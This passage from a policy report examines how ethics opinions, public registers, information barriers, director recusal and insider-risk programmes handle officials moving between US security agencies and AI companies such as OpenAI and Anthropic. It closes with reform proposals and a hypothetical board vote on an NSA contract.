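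| Recusal by a director | Some help | Good, if the rule is automatic | None |
| Insider-risk programme | Good for the company's secrets, poor for the government's | None | Worsens it |

### Written ethics opinions

The Pentagon has the most developed system of written advice, the opinions that section 847 of the 2008 defence authorisation act requires for officials who handled purchases worth more than $10 million. Levine, Barna and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations*, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, describe the procedure:

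1. Before taking a contractor's pay, the official files an online form about her government duties, the job on offer and what she would do in it.
2. An ethics lawyer from her old organisation asks for anything that is missing, which can take several rounds.
3. Within 30 days of receiving a complete request, the lawyer writes an opinion on how the rules apply to that job.
4. The company confirms that she has the opinion, or that she asked for it at least 30 days ago, before it pays her.
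5. If she changes employers within two years of leaving the department, she starts again.

A company that knowingly ignores the rule can lose the contract or face proceedings to bar it from other contracts. The department can discipline its staff but not people who have left, so the former official risks little. Even so, many defence contractors will not hire anyone from the Pentagon, including people the law does not cover, without an opinion.

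The department's paperwork has improved. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2014) found that the department had not kept all the required records in its central database, and POGO's *DoD Revolving Door Database Needs to Get into GEAR* quoted the inspectors' view that the incomplete database was of "marginal value". In 2016 the office still found organisations breaking the rules on issuing and filing opinions. By December 2019 it reported that organisations generally complied, and Congress later ended the compulsory reviews at the inspectors' suggestion. But the reviews checked whether officials received advice, not whether they followed it. In 2005 GAO's *Defense Ethics Program* found that ethics officials did not know of 53 misconduct allegations that had gone to inspectors general.

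Pentagon lawyers have concluded that section 847 does not cover "other transactions", flexible agreements that the department uses to buy prototypes outside its ordinary contracting rules. OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon agreement of June 2025 was one of these, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. An official whose only large purchase was that agreement could join OpenAI without asking for an opinion. She could still never represent the company to the government about the agreement, but nobody would have to tell her. Section 847 also does not cover the CIA, the FBI or the Commerce Department, whose staff may ask for advice but don't have to.

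### Public registers

An agency or company can publish a register of officials' names, old posts and new employers, which journalists, auditors or rival bidders can check against contracts.

The Pentagon's database of opinions on officials' job moves could serve as a public record of these moves, but the law does not open it to the public, as POGO complained to Congress. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, had to sue for a partial list. According to POGO's *New Database Tracks Revolving Door Between DoD and Defense Industry* (2013), the list showed 379 requests for opinions between January 2012 and May 2013. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman each appeared 13 times as a possible employer, Raytheon ten times and Boeing seven. The department censored the opinions it released so heavily that they revealed little. It also regularly deletes records more than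 five years old, so even a researcher with full access could not follow careers over a decade.

The lobbying register is public but covers few of the people this report concerns. The registration form includes a question about whether any of the firm's lobbyists held certain government posts in the previous twenty years. The Clerk of the House of Representatives has published one such form from an outside firm that lobbies for Anthropic. But a director who improves a sales pitch does not have to register, nor does an employee who spends less than a fifth of her time lobbying. Levine and colleagues found that about a quarter of the retired senior defence officials they studied worked for the hundred largest defence contractors, but well under 1% were registered lobbyists for them.

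No study appears to have measured whether publicity changes how officials behave, though registers would give researchers better data. The strongest objection to registers is that a complete list of people who left the NSA for AI companies would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for recruits. The CIA would also have to leave its undercover officers off any such list.

POGO has proposed a narrower database of ethics opinions, waivers and financial disclosures for political appointees, with classified information left out. It would cover Dan Driscoll but probably not Paul Nakasone, who was a career officer, and it would leave out nearly all the engineers. Security agencies might do better to name the chiefs who move, since those moves are public anyway, publish yearly totals for everyone else, and give inspectors general the full list.

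### Information barriers

Law firms have long hired people who know government secrets. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.11, which states have adopted with variations, a former government lawyer may not represent a client in a matter she worked on personally and substantially in government, unless the agency consents in writing. Her colleagues may still take the case if the firm screens her from it. The version published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch requires the firm to do this promptly, give her no part of the fee, and notify the agency in writing so that the agency can check that the firm has complied.

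In practice the firm locks her out of the files and tells everyone on the case not to discuss it with her. Commentary in the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* adds that the notice should describe her earlier work. She may receive her normal salary or partnership share, but no pay linked to the case. The Association defends the arrangement as a balance, arguing that barring the whole firm would deter lawyers from entering public service. Minnesota Lawyer (2024) pointed out that former government lawyers may face fewer restrictions than lawyers who change private firms, because their disqualification does not extend to "substantially related" matters.

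In New York, according to New York Legal Ethics, the agency cannot waive the conflict of a lawyer who holds certain confidential government information, but the rest of the firm can still work on the matter if that lawyer is walled off from it.

Investment banks build barriers because their advisers learn of takeovers that their traders could exploit. A bank keeps the two groups in separate offices and on separate computer systems. When an adviser needs a trader's help, a compliance officer approves and records the contact, and the trader may not deal in shares of the company involved until the news is public. Compliance staff also check trades against a confidential list of companies the bank is advising.

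Evidence on whether information barriers hold is mixed. Massimo Massa and Zahid Rehman found in 2008 that mutual funds increased their holdings in companies that had just borrowed from an affiliated bank, and profited from doing so, which suggests that information was crossing the barriers. In 2012 John Griffin, Tao Shu and Selim Topaloglu found little sign that banks' clients or trading desks exploited the banks' knowledge of coming deals. Both studies relied on the traces that leaks leave in trading records, and there would be no such trace if a former CIA officer told a colleague at OpenAI what a Pentagon buyer wants.

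AI companies can copy the law firms' method most easily for a single contract, by locking the former official out of the bid documents, excluding the contract from her bonus and telling the agency. An opponent in court who discovers a law firm's weak barrier can ask a judge to disqualify the whole firm, but AI companies have no such outside enforcer.

Secrecy causes the hardest problem. The company must know what to put behind the barrier, but a former official often cannot describe the classified programme she worked on. Her old agency's ethics and security staff could read her file and give the company a short unclassified list of subjects and offices to keep her away from, without giving reasons. The entries should be broad, such as "network equipment" rather than "routers made by one named firm", so that they don't reveal what the agency had been studying. No American rule appears to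 require such a list.

### Recusal by company directors

A director with a conflict normally tells the board, and the other directors decide whether it matters. If it does, she receives no papers on the subject, leaves the room and does not vote, and the minutes record her absence. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are incorporated, protects some deals from challenge if informed directors without a stake approve them. Under a 2025 amendment to its law, a professional or employment relationship, as well as money, can impair a director's judgement, though not every former job is a conflict.

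Recusal can fail without outsiders noticing, because a director may have shaped her colleagues' views long before the vote and few outsiders see the minutes. She may also have to step aside so often that she is of little use. Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board in 2023 because his investments in other AI companies could have created conflicts. A former official may also be unable to disclose the fact that creates her conflict, which would prevent the other directors from judging it.

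### Insider-risk programmes

Constantin reports that Anthropic told the *Financial Times* it used strict vetting, access controls and monitoring to manage insider risk. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Meta keeps its superintelligence team in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter. An insider-risk programme usually begins with background checks. Staff then get access only to the files their work requires, and the company records who opens them. Software flags unusual behaviour, such as a large download at night, and an investigator decides whether it has an innocent explanation.

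There is no public evidence of how well these programmes work at AI companies. One difficulty is that leakers are rare, so most of the people flagged may be innocent. Suppose that five of a company's 5,000 employees are leaking, and that the software flags 90% of leakers and 1% of everyone else. It will flag four or five leakers and about 50 innocent people, so roughly eleven in twelve of those flagged will be innocent. The programmes also depend on people reporting what they see. Before Jack Teixeira, an airman, was caught posting secret documents online in 2023, supervisors had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need and had failed to report it properly.

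These programmes protect model weights and research far better than they protect government secrets. If a former NSA officer mentions a classified fact in a company chat, the software cannot recognise it, and recording the message creates another copy. Monitoring can also frighten staff who have a lawful warning to give.

### What AI companies publish

Anthropic has explained most fully how it guards against the influence of its own money. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company listed its shares, describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect a majority of the board. When Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust, Anthropic stated that trustees own no shares and are paid only for their time and service. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* states the same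 purpose for the trust.

This guards against trustees who might profit from a reckless decision, but not against a trustee's attachment to an agency. Richard Fontaine sits on both the trust and the advisory council, and owning no shares does not settle whether he should take part when military or intelligence uses of Anthropic's models are in dispute.

When Anthropic introduced the council, it usefully named members' outside posts. Roy Blunt, for instance, sits on the board of the cyber company Nightwing and works for HB Strategies, a lobbying firm. But Anthropic did not explain in the announcement when members must step aside.

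Listed companies must disclose more than private ones. American securities rules require them to report deals above $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive or a close relative of either has a material interest. Nasdaq also requires a public code of conduct and prompt disclosure when a board waives it for a director or executive. These rules will expose many financial conflicts at Anthropic, but they don't count a former post at the NSA as an interest to disclose. The rules on deals and waivers also don't cover outside advisers.

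OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" among employees and stakeholders, without explaining how. In January 2024 *Wired* reported that the company had refused to show its conflict-of-interest policy, although it had promised in tax filings to give the public copies. That March OpenAI announced that it had strengthened the policy. Google's public code of conduct, which applies to Google DeepMind, covers conflicts from investments, outside jobs and personal relationships. None of the three companies appears to have announced a rule on when directors, advisers or staff must stay out of dealings with an agency they used to work for.

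### Proposals to go further

Senator Elizabeth Warren has introduced several versions of a Pentagon ethics bill since 2019. It would bar large contractors from hiring senior defence officials for four years after they leave, lengthen the lobbying ban to four years and make contractors report which former officials they employ. The best evidence for longer limits is that companies win more contracts after hiring people who have recently left an agency, and that an official's contacts stay valuable while her old subordinates remain in their posts. The best evidence against them comes from interviews by Levine and colleagues, which suggested fairly strongly, though anecdotally, that existing rules made it harder to recruit political appointees and technical specialists. The same researchers found that the rules had no measurable effect on how long defence officials stayed.

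A ban on taking the job, which Warren's bill includes, is easier to enforce than a ban on contacts, because phone calls may not leave a record the way a salary does. American law already has a narrow version for banking. A senior examiner who spent two or more of her last twelve months in charge of examining a bank may not accept pay from it for a year after she leaves. The same rule would suit a government evaluator who had spent months testing one AI company's models. But a ban covering all officials would keep companies from hiring them to catch spies, work that helps the public as well as the company.

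Some central banks pay former staff during a cooling-off period. The European Central Bank, for example, can give an allowance to those who are out of work because its rules keep them from taking a job. Paying people makes a ban less of a punishment for public service, and it need not cost much. Paying 100 leavers a year's salary of $200,000 each would cost $20 million, a tenth of the ceiling on OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement. But a government salary will not match what an AI company offers, and it would not keep engineers' skills current, so paid cooling-off periods suit former chiefs better than engineers.

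Public reporting by companies is the cheapest proposal. The Senate's defence bill of 2007 would have required contractors to send the Pentagon a yearly list of former officials whom they had begun paying within two years of the officials leaving office. The final law dropped this requirement but kept the written opinions. The strongest argument for reviving it is that the lists contractors gave GAO were very incomplete. A public list could expose names to foreign spies, and companies can object that it makes ordinary career moves look suspicious.

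Many people in government want to loosen the rules. Former officials explain to companies what the military needs and how to sell to it, and interviewees in the study by Levine and colleagues said many firms new to defence would never enter the market without that help. The rules also limit people moving into government. A software expert who must stay out of her former employer's affairs for two years may be useless on the project that needs her. These arguments carry weight when the government depends on a few AI companies. But the interviewees included 38 current and former officials whose careers the rules restrict, and the big AI companies no longer need an introduction to the Pentagon. The case for looser rules is strongest for engineers entering government and for small companies, and much weaker for a retired general joining OpenAI.

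### A board votes on the old agency's contract

Suppose a former NSA director who left three years ago sits on the board of an AI company. The agency wants to use the company's model to sort intercepted messages, with fewer restrictions than other customers accept, and the board must vote on whether to agree. She knows from a classified trial in her last year at the agency that a rival's model made dangerous mistakes at this task, and she suspects her company's model would too.

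Her cooling-off periods are over, and the permanent bar on representing the company does not cover board votes, so the company has to set its own rule. She probably learned of these limits from the written opinion she obtained when she joined.

If she argues against the contract without giving reasons, her colleagues will guess that she knows something, and they would guess the same if she stepped aside only for this vote. The board should therefore have agreed when it appointed her that she would take no part in decisions about the NSA's contracts or the terms on which it uses the company's models. The company would keep those papers from her and tell the sales staff not to consult her. Her absence would then reveal nothing, and nobody would need to decide whether loyalty, conviction or her shares had influenced her.

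It is hard to decide how much such a rule should cover. OpenAI's 2025 agreement came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, so a rule limited to the NSA would not have applied to Nakasone in that case. Extending the rule to the whole Defense Department would keep a director out of most of the company's security business, which may be the subject they understand best. A reasonable compromise is to cover the director's old agency for as long as they serve on the board, and the rest of the department for two to four years. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether Nakasone takes part in decisions about defence contracts.

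Recusal would protect the secret and the vote, but the other directors would still not know about the failed trial. Before they decide, they can ask the NSA for its test results and have a cleared employee who never worked there examine them. The NSA may refuse. The former director could urge the NSA to warn the company, but that might count as representing the company, so she should ask the agency's ethics lawyers first. The board can also run its own tests on the task and insist on the right to suspend the model's use if it performs badly. Even if the contract is secret, the company can publish the recusal rule and report each year how many times it applied.
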